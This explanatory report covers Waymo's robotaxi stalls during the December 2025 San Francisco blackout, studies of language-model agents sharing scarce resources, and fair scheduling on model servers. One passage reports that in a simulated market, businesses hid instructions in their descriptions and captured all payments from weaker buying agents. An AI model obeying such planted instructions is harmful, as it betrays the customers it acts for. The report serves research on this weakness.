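The cars belonged to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi division. A fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune. San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, estimates that roughly 30% of the city lost power. Many traffic lights went dark.

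According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout, the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but may ask remote staff for confirmation before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo describes how it handles a car's request for advice. The system matches the request with an available agent who is certified for that kind of question. The agent sends advice, which the car's software may reject, and then returns to a shared pool. An answer normally takes seconds, and the software usually settles the question before the answer arrives.

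### How the evening went

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline to its state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. The city's account comes from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency that runs the city's buses and trams filed for itself and the police, fire and emergency departments. The table combines the two accounts.

| Time | Event |
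|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights fail. Waymo's cars cross dark junctions without notable trouble. |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic. |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power. |
| 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, and answers slow down. |
| 5:14 pm | The city dispatches an ambulance, which a disabled Waymo car stops on the way. |
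| 5:28 pm | City staff call Waymo's hotline for first responders and ask it to move the car. |
| 5:32 pm | The city sends firefighters to a burning building. A Waymo car blocks one of the units. |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls the hotline about that car and is still on hold ten minutes later. |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service. City staff call again about the ambulance. |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Most incident reports reached the city between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension. Some reports were probably delayed, and cars finishing trips or returning to depots still had to cross dark junctions.

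Waymo's staff told city supervisors that more cars requested help as the outage dragged on, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The sun set just before 5 pm, which may also have made junctions harder to judge, though that is a guess. The company didn't stop the service immediately because it wanted riders to reach their destinations safely, and PG&E's estimates for restoring power proved too optimistic.

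### Counting the stopped cars

SFCTA reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled and that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand in at least 63 instances. The first figure probably counts stops rather than cars. Waymo's filing reports 829 cars in the outage area between noon and 11 pm and 1,593 "stoppage events", meaning stops of two minutes or more in which a car can't proceed without outside help. Over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, which leaves at most 64 that did not, consistent with SFCTA's figure of 63.

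Even 1,593 is a poor measure of the backlog. Waymo points out that it includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that only a manual review could show whether a car needed help. The count also treats a two-minute stop and an hour-long one equally. The figure of 7,000 crossings doesn't include how long the cars waited first, and a car that stood at a dark signal for ten minutes before crossing presumably counts as a success.

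Waymo at first refused to release the number of stops. At a conference with the regulator on 9 January 2026, its representative cited trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, the company voluntarily disclosed the number.

### Who bore the delay

SFMTA found 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. A rideshare driver told the regulator that he had sat in heavy rain behind a stalled Waymo car with nobody in it to talk to.

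Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes. SFMTA believes they spent most of that time on hold, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes. They were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo himself.

The city admits it can't cleanly separate the effect of the stalled cars from that of the power cut, which would have jammed the streets anyway. It also believes many incidents went unrecorded because staff put their normal duties first. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders moved its cars, while the city has records of at least four.

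It is clearer who was harmed than how much. Waymo's cars queued for the attention of its remote staff, but an empty car loses nothing by waiting. The people in the ambulance and on the buses lost a great deal and had no place in that queue. Briscoe's proposal for computer networks, which would make users answerable for the delay they impose on others, would have made Waymo answerable for these delays.

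The ambulance crew had the hotline, but that was backed up too. SFCTA reports that Waymo blamed the slow answers on the same surge in requests. In its letter, Waymo counts the specialists who deal with police and arrange towing among its remote agents. This suggests that the two queues shared some staff, but the company hasn't published who was answering what that evening.

### How the backlog grows

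Human drivers also slow down at dark junctions, but each supplies the attention needed to cross, while Waymo's cars shared the attention of a small pool of remote agents. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Those figures are from February 2026, and the staffing on the night of the blackout isn't public.

A simple model illustrates how such a pool becomes overloaded. Suppose 800 cars are on the road, roughly as many as Waymo had in the outage area, and 20 staff each take half a minute per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. The staffing figures are invented. On an ordinary day, each car sends a request after every 40 minutes of driving, so 20 arrive per minute and the staff easily keep up. When the traffic lights fail, each car sends one after every 10 minutes of driving. Requests then arrive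 at 80 a minute, and the backlog at first grows by 40 cars a minute.

It grows more slowly as more cars stop, because a stopped car doesn't send new requests. Let $N$ be the number of cars, $C$ the number of answers per minute and $T$ the minutes of driving between one car's requests. If $N/T$ is greater than $C$, the number of cars waiting, $W$, and the wait per request, $w$, level off at

$$W = N - CT, \qquad w = \frac{N}{C} - T$$

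In the example, about 250 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and the number levels off at 400, half the fleet. The table shows how these figures depend on how often cars need help.

| Minutes of driving between requests | Requests per minute at first | Cars waiting | Wait per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | Almost none | Under a minute |
| 20 | 40 | Almost none | Under a minute |
| 16 | 50 | 160 | 4 minutes |
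| 10 | 80 | 400 | 10 minutes |
| 5 | 160 | 600 | 15 minutes |

Raising requests from 20 to 40 a minute does almost no harm, but raising them to 80 stops half the fleet. This fits Waymo's account of an uneventful afternoon followed by a sudden pile-up at about 5 pm. If the lights came back on, the backlog of 400 would take another 16 minutes to clear.

The model leaves out gridlock, which probably made things worse by giving cars more reasons to request help. It also assumes that a car can't proceed without an answer, although Waymo's software often resolves the problem without one.

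Sharing staff between many cars works well when the cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a double-parked van on one street and roadworks on another. If unrelated requests average 20 a minute, chance would almost never produce more than 40 in a minute. A power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem, and because they run the same software, they respond in the same way. Large numbers of similar software agents can overload a server for the same reason.

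Under the model, Waymo could solve the problem by doubling its staff, halving the number of requests per car, or halving the number of cars on the road. The extra staff would be idle most of the time on ordinary days. Zoox, another robotaxi company, wrote in its own letter to Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer cars available if necessary. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of driverless cars, called the blackout an "operational management failure" in Fortune and argued that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. Refusing new entries also produced most of the benefit in Dresner and Stone's simulated crashes.

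### The order in which staff answered

The order in which the staff answered requests on 20 December isn't public. Waymo's letter describes how a request reaches an available agent, but not what happens when none is available, and the company withheld its internal procedures as confidential. SFCTA reports that Waymo has since set up a kind of triage for operational problems. This may mean the earlier order took little account of urgency, but that is an inference.

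If every request takes equally long to answer, the order of answering changes which cars are waiting but not how many. In the model, moving five cars that are blocking emergency vehicles to the front of the queue would delay every other request by 7.5 seconds, which is tiny compared with a 40-minute delay to an ambulance. But the staff would have to know which cars to move up, and the dispatchers who could tell them were on hold.

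In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggests that the order in which requests are answered could also affect the total delay. He stresses that he is speculating, but he has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry and thinks they can make delays spiral. Pictures from the blackout show some robotaxis blocking one another. Answering a car stuck behind another stalled car doesn't help until the one in front moves, much as cars in Dresner and Stone's early simulations booked slots they couldn't use.

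### What Waymo changed

Waymo apologised at a hearing of the city's Board of Supervisors on 2 March 2026. The company's staff took responsibility for the poor communication with the city, but declined to disclose how long stalled cars had blocked traffic or how many cars each remote agent covers. They also gave no date for increasing capacity.

Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of requests. It now gets an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and it can mark a region as blacked out. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told the hearing that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote staff at dark lights (Wang 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In the model, this is equivalent to raising $T$, which can remove the backlog without more staff.

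It also removes a safety check when the streets are most chaotic. Waymo introduced the check early on and now regards it as unsuited to a larger fleet. Waymo may well be right, since its cars had crossed dark junctions all afternoon without notable trouble, and remote advice isn't always good. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. Waymo has published no comparison of how safely its cars cross dark junctions with and without remote confirmation.

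A blackout alert also works only for blackouts. An earthquake or a flood could cause hundreds of cars to request help at once for another reason, and the company would need spare staff or a quick way to take cars off the road.

### Regulation after the blackout

In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that the outage shows the need to regulate remote assistance. California adopted new rules four months later. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the main requirements:

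- Companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds.
- When emergency officials close off an area, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes.
- Companies must report when their cars become immobilised.
- The state may limit the size of a company's fleet when public safety requires it.

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department first published the rules for comment in April 2025, so they weren't a response to the blackout, although the department revised them again in early 2026. The 30-second rule would have helped most on 20 December, because it gives the people affected by a stopped car a fast way to reach somebody who can move it. The announced standards for remote staff cover qualifications, permits and training, but not how many staff must be on duty or how quickly they must answer the cars. There are no federal standards, according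 to Markey's office, which found that all seven companies it questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene.

Digital Policy Alert reports that the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026. Three days later, Waymo cars clogged streets again after the Fourth of July fireworks. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes how cars idling in the gridlock ran out of battery. The cause was different from that of the December blackout, but one event again disabled many cars in the same fleet at once.

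Mayor Daniel Lurie cited both episodes in a letter asking the state for tougher standards, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). He wrote that the manual controls that let first responders move the cars had reportedly failed on 4 July. He also wants companies to prove that their systems can handle large incidents. The state regulator still approved a large expansion of Waymo's service in August, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo announces big CA service expansion across Bay Area, Los Angeles* (2026).

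In November, California barred Waymo from freeways, an order that KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links to incidents in construction zones. The next day, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service because of heavy rain and flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). Taking cars off the road avoids a backlog of requests, but passengers then have to find another way home in the storm.

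## Language-model agents sharing a limited resource

Some shared resources have no coordinator, so each agent decides for itself how much to take. Researchers have started to test how language-model agents behave under these conditions, mostly in small games where a model reads a description of the situation and chooses a move each round. This work goes back to GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which most groups of agents failed to preserve a renewable resource.

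### Guessing how many others will ask

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, had three or four agents compete for one or two units of a resource over 30 to 100 rounds. In each round, every agent requests a unit or stays out, without communicating. If requests exceed units, the system overloads and every request fails. An agent gains a point for requesting when there is room or for staying out when the system overloads, and loses a point otherwise. Each agent knows the number of agents, the capacity and the number of requests in the last 5 to 10 rounds.

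With four agents sharing two units of the resource, larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) in 53.8%. Four players deciding by coin toss would overload it in 31.25% of rounds.

The coin toss is a demanding benchmark because the scoring doesn't reward it. When exactly two agents request, the group has used the resource perfectly, but the two that stayed out each lose a point. Suppose all four request independently with the same probability $p$. An agent has no reason to prefer either move when

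$$(1-p)^3 + 3p(1-p)^2 = p^3$$

A selfish player has no reason to prefer requesting over staying out when two chances are equal: that at most one of the other three players requests, which leaves room, and that all three do, in which case staying out wins. This happens when each player requests with probability $p \approx 0.65$, which overloads the system in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models therefore did about as well as selfish players who can't communicate.

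The larger models did worse than that, but the evidence is shaky. Mori and Johnson warn that the runs also differed in the agents' personalities and in how randomness was added. They also place 19 of the 20 agents from the large-model runs with four players in a group that contributed to an overload in only 21% of rounds on average, but with overloads in 72.5% of rounds and at least three requests in each overload, the average across all 20 agents should have been at least 54%.

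Mori and Johnson suspect that the agents reason alike and therefore move together. If $N$ agents each request with probability $p$ and the correlation between any two is $\rho$, the variance of total demand is

$$Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]$$

A correlation of 0.1 between agents' moves raises the variance of total demand by 30% with four agents and makes it almost eleven times as large with 100. Correlation is a good reason to worry about large groups, but it doesn't explain these results well, because the moves of agents in groups of three with identical personalities were almost uncorrelated. These groups overloaded the system because the agents asked too often. With one unit available, three "optimists" overloaded it in 89% of rounds and three "risk-averse" agents in 25%.

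About a quarter of all agents were cautious, requesting the resource in only a fifth of rounds, and their longest spell without it averaged 73.5 rounds. Three agents never got the resource in 100 rounds. Unlike Au and colleagues' lock at a junction, the game did not improve an agent's chances after a long wait.

### A reserve that refills itself

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave the agents a shared resource whose past use affects how much is available later. Four copies of one model each manage a small electricity producer with a daytime surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and a night-time demand of 10 kWh. They share a reserve that holds 60 kWh and starts half full. Each agent decides how much to store privately, contribute to the reserve, draw from it and save by switching things off. The agents can't communicate. The prompt asks each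 to keep its own supply going and warns that heavy use can reduce how much the reserve can supply to the whole group later.

A reserve of $S$ kWh with capacity $K$ gains $rS(1-S/K)$ each day, where $r$ sets how fast it refills. The gain is highest when the reserve is half full and zero when it is empty. The four agents together need 11 kWh from the reserve every night. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied only $r$, with ten runs of 24 rounds for each model and setting. The table gives the average shortfall below the half-full level.

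| Highest daily refill | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 kWh | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

At the slowest setting, the agents almost emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs. Ignoring wear and storage losses, avoiding this would have required each agent to give up less than half a kWh a night, under 5% of its demand.

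Selfishness alone doesn't explain the failure. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested players would keep the reserve healthy if they valued each round at 95% of the one before, but would drain it about as much as the models did if they valued it at 90%. The models therefore behaved like impatient players, although poor planning could produce the same result. The agents didn't know the game would end after 24 rounds, so they had no known deadline that would justify running the reserve down, and it was typically empty between rounds 14 and 20. More reasoning cut Gemini's shortfall from 45.5% to 10.2% but didn't help the other two models.

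In a shortage, the reserve cut all requests by the same proportion. This rule treats the agents equally, but it takes effect only when the reserve can no longer meet demand. A coordinator that limited each night's withdrawals to the day's refill would act earlier.

Agents might also make such rules themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), a successor to GovSim, five agents could write and vote on their own rules. This raised the chance of all five surviving by 22.5 percentage points when there was enough for everyone, but the advantage disappeared when harvesting could not support them all.

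### Bidding for a share

An auction gives the whole crossing to one car, but bidders can divide a resource such as network capacity. Under the Kelly mechanism, named after Frank Kelly, who introduced it for communication networks in 1997, agent $i$ pays its bid $x_i$ and receives

$$d_i = \frac{x_i}{\sum_j x_j}\,C$$

where $C$ is the capacity. If a unit is worth $v_i$ to the agent, its profit is $v_i d_i - x_i$.

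Suppose two agents share one unit, which is worth 2 to each. If both bid 0.5, each gets half and earns a profit of 0.5, and neither can do better by changing its bid alone. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but earns 0.9. The low bids are hard to sustain because if one agent raises its bid to 0.35, it earns about 1.21 and the other earns 0.34.

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) ran this game with agents based on Gemini Pro. Agents told to maximise the current round's profit settled on the selfish bids. With ten rounds and a different prompt, two agents lowered their bids together and came close to the best joint profit. However, that prompt explained that lower bids would benefit everyone and advised the agents to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. The agents could follow this strategy, but the experiment doesn't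 show whether they would have found it themselves. Cooperation broke down in larger groups when agents received only the total of all actions, although the total is all an agent needs to work out its own profit.

Cooperation of this kind isn't necessarily good for allocation. The agents save money at the expense of whoever runs the resource. If the unit is worth 2 to one agent and 1 to the other, selfish bidding gives the first agent two thirds of it, while matching low bids split it evenly and no longer show who needs it more. Yao and colleagues found that agents acted alike when their valuations differed slightly and acted selfishly when the gap was large.

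### Agreeing without negotiating

*Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, November 2026) found much better coordination in simulations of two to six robots on a grid, where each robot had to reach a different goal. The robots' models ranked the goals and exchanged rankings once. When several robots chose the same goal, each model separately named the robot that should have it.

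Suppose robot 1 is 3 steps from the contested goal and 5 from another, while robot 2 is 4 steps from the contested goal and 8 from the other. If robot 2 gets the contested goal, both robots reach their goals in 5 steps. Under a fixed rule favouring the lower-numbered robot, this would take 8 steps.

The tests covered seven small open models and 8,511 conflicts. With five of the models, the robots agreed at the first attempt in more than 90% of conflicts, and Google's Gemma 4 12B had the highest rate at 99.0%. The rates for two Llama models were 70.7% and 60.6%. Most conflicts involved two robots, where random choices would agree half the time, so 60.6% is not much better than chance.

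Every model also finished sooner on average than the fixed rule with the same rankings, by 0.3 to 2.8 steps. The two Gemma models took about 13.8 steps, compared with 13.2 for the best possible assignment. Sinishaw and colleagues found the best assignment by checking every possibility, which is easy with six robots. Since all the robots had the same table of distances, each could have run that calculation itself and reached the same answer.

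This success doesn't contradict the overuse in the other games, because the robots had a different problem:

| | What an agent is trying to do | What the group needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity game | Score its own points | Some agents request, others stay out | Frequent overloads |
| Energy reserve | Keep its own supply going | Everyone holds back a little | Depletion when refilling is slow |
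| Kelly mechanism | Maximise its own profit | Low bids, if the group is the bidders | Success with a prompt that explains how |
| Robots and goals | Minimise the time until the last robot arrives | Everyone names the same robot | Over 90% agreement in five of seven models |

The robots all receive the same payoff, so none gains by taking a goal that another needs more. In the energy game, an agent that holds back bears the whole loss but shares the benefit with three others.

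Similarity between agents also helps the robots but hurts in the capacity game. Two copies of a model with the same information tend to give the same answer, which is what the robots need. In the capacity game, two agents must request and two must stay out, but nothing determines which two. A coordinator could solve this by numbering the agents and letting them take turns.

### When the fastest offer wins

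Agents can also favour speed when they choose between offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated markets at Microsoft in which language-model agents bought meals or contractors' services for customers from agents representing businesses. The markets had either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses.

Depending on the model and market, the buying agents chose the first offer they received 60–100% of the time and rarely chose the third. In the mildest case, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first, and warn that businesses would gain more from faster replies than from better offers.

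The ratio compares early offers with late ones, so it doesn't measure how much worse a fast offer could be and still win. In a related test of the order of search results, the businesses were identical. If the offers in the speed test were identical too, customers lost nothing by taking the first one. But other results suggest that haste can hurt customers. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, their total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues think that accepting poor early offers contributed to these losses.

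First come, first served rewards speed, regardless of the quality or urgency of the requests. If a server becomes free and a program requests it within 50 milliseconds while a person takes 3 seconds, the program always wins. If the coordinator instead collects requests for 5 seconds and then draws lots, the two have an even chance, provided each has sent only one request. The server would stand idle for those 5 seconds unless the coordinator collected requests while the server was still busy, much as Schepperle and Böhm's auctions opened future crossing times in blocks.

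### Language models as allocators

A language model could also act as the coordinator. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models hand out questions to 12 smaller models of varying ability over about 100 rounds. Their score multiplies efficiency, measured as correct answers relative to cost, by fairness, measured as 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each recipient got. The table compares some of the models with simple rules.

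| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: fewest tasks so far | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: best returns so far | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, the best model | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5 with high reasoning, the worst model | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Rule: one of the six with the best returns | 0.534 | 34.3 | 17.0 |

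Random choice beat 15 of the 20 models. No model was as fair as random choice or as efficient as the rule that favoured the best returns. The comparison may be a little harsh on the models, because their input kept only the last three rounds, while the rules used running totals. A badly chosen rule could also do worse than every model, as the last row shows.

The models' priorities also shifted with the wording of the prompt. Threatening penalties for inequality made ten of the models fairer by 0.08 on average but reduced efficiency. Limiting DeepSeek-V3 to one-sentence answers cut its fairness from 0.59 to 0.45. This sensitivity to wording would make it hard for participants to predict how a model acting as coordinator would treat them.

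They might also try to influence it. In Bansal and colleagues' market, businesses that hid instructions in their descriptions often captured all the payments from weaker models, including GPT-4o, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost entirely resisted. A program that counts tasks doesn't read descriptions, so hidden instructions wouldn't affect it.

When the cost of each assignment is known, a language model can at most match an exact algorithm. In *Self-Resource Allocation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked models to match workers to tasks at the lowest total cost, and compared their answers with those of the Hungarian algorithm, which always finds the best match in time proportional to the cube of the number of tasks. Larger models were more accurate but cost much more to run. In a simulated kitchen, where the best plan wasn't known in advance, a model that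 drew up a plan and left the details to other agents did better than one that dictated every move.

Newer models may be more useful in such open-ended settings. *OutfitterBench* (2026) tests seven models on managing a business's limited resources over a season, in two simulated worlds. A fixed rule called Calendar earned about 1,120 yuan on average and beat Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek and Opus in both worlds. OpenAI's Sol beat the rule in both and earned about 2,557 yuan, though in only two runs.

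### From four agents to thousands

The percentages from these games shouldn't be applied to real systems. Most of the games had two to six agents, often copies of one model, and changing the prompt could make frequent overloads rare. Many of the models were also small or old, and stronger ones may plan better.

The effect of incentives is more likely to carry over, and it is probably worse in larger groups. Suppose each agent can keep one unit or put it into a common pot, which the coordinator doubles and divides equally. With four agents, a contributor gets back half a unit. With 256, it gets back less than a hundredth of a unit, so it loses almost everything it put in, although everyone would still be better off if all contributed.

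Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested this game and two others in groups of up to 256. Three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, wrote cooperative and selfish strategies as code, and the code then played the games. Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who tended to copy whoever was doing better. In the larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone ended up with poor results. The strategies could react to what others did, but the models couldn't rewrite them during a game, as a live agent might.

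Willis and colleagues give the example of many assistants sharing an online service that slows down when too many use it heavily. The games resemble that situation most closely when the agents are anonymous, can't communicate and face no limit on what they take. Real services can identify accounts and refuse requests, remedies that the agents in these games didn't have. The games also had no human participants, so they can't show how long a person would wait in a queue full of agents.

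## Model servers and code platforms under agent traffic

A company that serves a language model to many customers can make any request wait. Its servers work on a batch of requests at once. When a request finishes, a scheduler fills the free space from the queue, and most serving software picks whichever request arrived first.

Suppose a server finishes one request per second, and an agent checking a large program sends it 600 at once. A person who asks a question a moment later waits ten minutes for an answer that takes one second to produce. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) calls this a lack of isolation, because one client's volume slows down clients who send very little.

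Many services limit how many requests each client may send per minute. Sheng and colleagues object that such a limit restricts a client even when the server is otherwise idle. It also counts a request of 2,000 tokens the same as one of 200.

### Serving whoever has received least

Sheng and colleagues' scheduler, the virtual token counter, keeps a running total of the service each client has received. Each input token adds $w_p$ to the total and each output token adds $w_q$. The second weight is normally larger, because a server can read many input tokens at once but has to generate output one token at a time. The scheduler works as follows:

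1. When a client with nothing in the queue sends a request, the scheduler raises that client's counter to the lowest counter among the clients already waiting, unless it is higher already.
2. When the batch has room, the scheduler takes the earliest request from the client with the lowest counter.
3. It charges that client for the input tokens immediately.
4. It charges for each output token as the server produces it.

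Updating the counters step by step matters because nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be. In the example, the person's counter starts at the same value as the agent's, so the person's question is served after a request or two.

Without the first step, a client returning after a quiet week would get almost all of the server's capacity until its total caught up with everyone else's. The drawback is that clients gain nothing by using less, whereas the Karma memory allocator gives credits to users who lend their share.

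Sheng and colleagues prove a limit on how unequal the service can become. If clients $f$ and $g$ both have requests waiting throughout a period, the service they receive in it, $W_f$ and $W_g$, satisfies

$$|W_f - W_g| \le 2\max(w_p L,\ w_q M)$$

where $L$ is the longest input allowed and $M$ is the number of tokens that fit in a batch. Suppose a batch holds 10,000 tokens and an output token counts as 2. The gap then never exceeds 40,000, or 20,000 output tokens, whether the two clients compete for a minute or a day. They also prove that any scheduler that always fills the batch and never interrupts a running request can end up with a gap of $w_q M$, which is 20,000 here. A better rule of that kind could therefore at most halve the guaranteed limit.

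An operator can also give clients different weights. Each token counts half as much toward the recorded usage of a client with a weight of 2, so when the server is busy, that client receives twice as much service as a client with a weight of 1.

### Jobs made of many requests

An agent working on a task may send hundreds of requests, each building on the last. Small delays to each request can add up to a long delay for the task, so a scheduler that treats every request fairly may still treat tasks unfairly.

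*Justitia* (2025) schedules whole jobs. It works out the order in which jobs would finish if they all shared the server's memory equally, then serves them in that order, giving each as much memory as it can use. Suppose two jobs arrive together and would take 10 and 30 seconds alone. With equal sharing, they finish after 20 and 40 seconds. If the server runs the shorter job first, that job finishes after 10 seconds and the longer one still finishes after 40.

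*Justitia* gives each job a finishing time when it arrives, measured on a virtual clock that runs more slowly when more jobs are active. Later arrivals don't change that time, so the method doesn't have to recalculate it. But it needs to know roughly how much work a job involves at the start. Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, consider that hard to predict, because agents retry failed steps and change course.

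They measure what has already happened instead. A job's slowdown is its waiting and running time on the shared server, divided by the time the same work would take alone. They normalise it by dividing it by the slowdown an equal split would give. If a job needs 10 minutes alone and takes 30 minutes on a server it shares with two others, its slowdown is 3 but its normalised slowdown is 1, because it received exactly its one-third share. A value above 1 means that the job has received less than its fair share.

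By this measure, caching can speed up the typical job but make the worst delays longer. After each request, the server can keep its working memory of the conversation so it doesn't have to process the whole text again next time. But that cache takes up space while the agent runs a test or searches the web, and other agents may have to wait for that space. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, keeping the cache lowered the median normalised slowdown from 1.4 to 1.0 but raised the 99th percentile from 6.6 to 10.7.

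Their own system, Duru, prioritises the jobs furthest behind their fair share. If memory is full and a waiting job's score passes a threshold, Duru admits it anyway and pauses other jobs, much like the lock that Au and colleagues added to automated junctions. Across several models and sets of recorded agent traffic, Duru cut the 99th percentile of normalised slowdown by 44% on average. Its throughput was 92% to 127% of the best existing systems'.

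Lee and colleagues give an agent and all its sub-agents a single share, so a job with twenty sub-agents gets no more than a job with one. But their definition doesn't stop a user from getting more shares by starting twenty separate jobs. Short jobs also gain priority faster, because waiting 30 seconds adds 1 to the slowdown of a 30-second job and only 0.05 to that of a 10-minute job. The recorded traffic came from users who had no reason to exploit these rules.

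### When jobs need different resources

Some jobs need mostly memory and others mostly processing, so an equal share of one resource may be useless to a user who is short of the other. Ali Ghodsi, Matei Zaharia and colleagues proposed dominant resource fairness in 2011 to handle this. A user's dominant share is the largest fraction they hold of any one resource. The scheduler next runs a task for the user with the smallest dominant share, which applies max-min fairness to those shares.

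In their example, a cluster has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, and each of user B's needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte. The rule lets A run three tasks and B two. A holds 12 of the 18 gigabytes and B holds 6 of the 9 processors, so both have a dominant share of two thirds. With half of each resource, A could have run only two tasks and B one.

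Ghodsi and colleagues wanted a strategy-proof rule because cluster users had already gamed simpler ones. Yahoo had separate quotas for the map and reduce stages of its data-processing jobs. One user noticed that map slots were scarce and disguised map work as long reduce tasks. A large search company offered dedicated machines to users who could guarantee to keep them busy, and some users added infinite loops to their code to make the machines look busy.

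Users gain nothing by padding their requests under dominant resource fairness. If A claimed to need 3 processors per task, each task would count as a third of the cluster instead of two ninths. Both users would then get enough resources for one and a half tasks, so A would lose half its output.

The theory assumes that each user needs resources in fixed proportions. Language-model jobs don't fit this assumption well, because their memory use grows as the conversation gets longer, and a long conversation also slows down the others in the batch. When Lee and colleagues ran jobs with 16,000-token prompts on the same server as jobs with 176,000-token prompts, the short jobs' normalised slowdown was 19–24% higher. They measure everything in time partly because memory, processing and data transfer have no common unit.

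### One person against ten accounts

All of these rules take the list of participants as given. Suppose a server produces 1,100 tokens a second, and a person with one account competes with an operator running agents under ten accounts. If all eleven accounts always have requests waiting, equal shares give each account 100 tokens a second, so the person gets 100 and the operator gets 1,000. With 100 accounts, the operator would get 99% of the server's output.

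The harm depends on what the person is doing. Someone chatting with a model reads only a few tokens a second, so 100 a second is plenty. Sheng and colleagues prove that a client who asks for sufficiently less than an equal share gets all its requests served. The ten accounts mainly hurt people with heavy workloads, such as a researcher processing thousands of documents.

Light users may also wait longer, though. When a client has nothing queued or running, the guarantee on the wait for its next request is

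$$\text{wait} \le \frac{2(n-1)\max(w_p L,\ w_q M)}{a}$$

where $n$ is the number of clients and $a$ is the server's lowest processing rate. The bound doesn't depend on how many requests the others send, but it does depend on how many accounts they have. Going from one rival account to ten makes it ten times as long.

Counting people or organisations instead would change the result, but not always in the individual's favour. The table adds a company with 50 employees, each with one account, and assumes everyone always has requests waiting.

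| Unit that gets an equal share | The person | The ten-account operator | The company | Each employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | 1.6% | 16.4% | 82.0% | 1.6% |
| Person | 1.9% | 1.9% | 96.2% | 1.9% |
| Paying customer | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.7% |

Counting people is the fairest of the three if fairness means everyone's work matters equally, but the server would have to know which accounts belong to the same person. Counting paying customers requires only billing records, but it leaves the company's employees worst off, and a company could respond by opening an account for each department.

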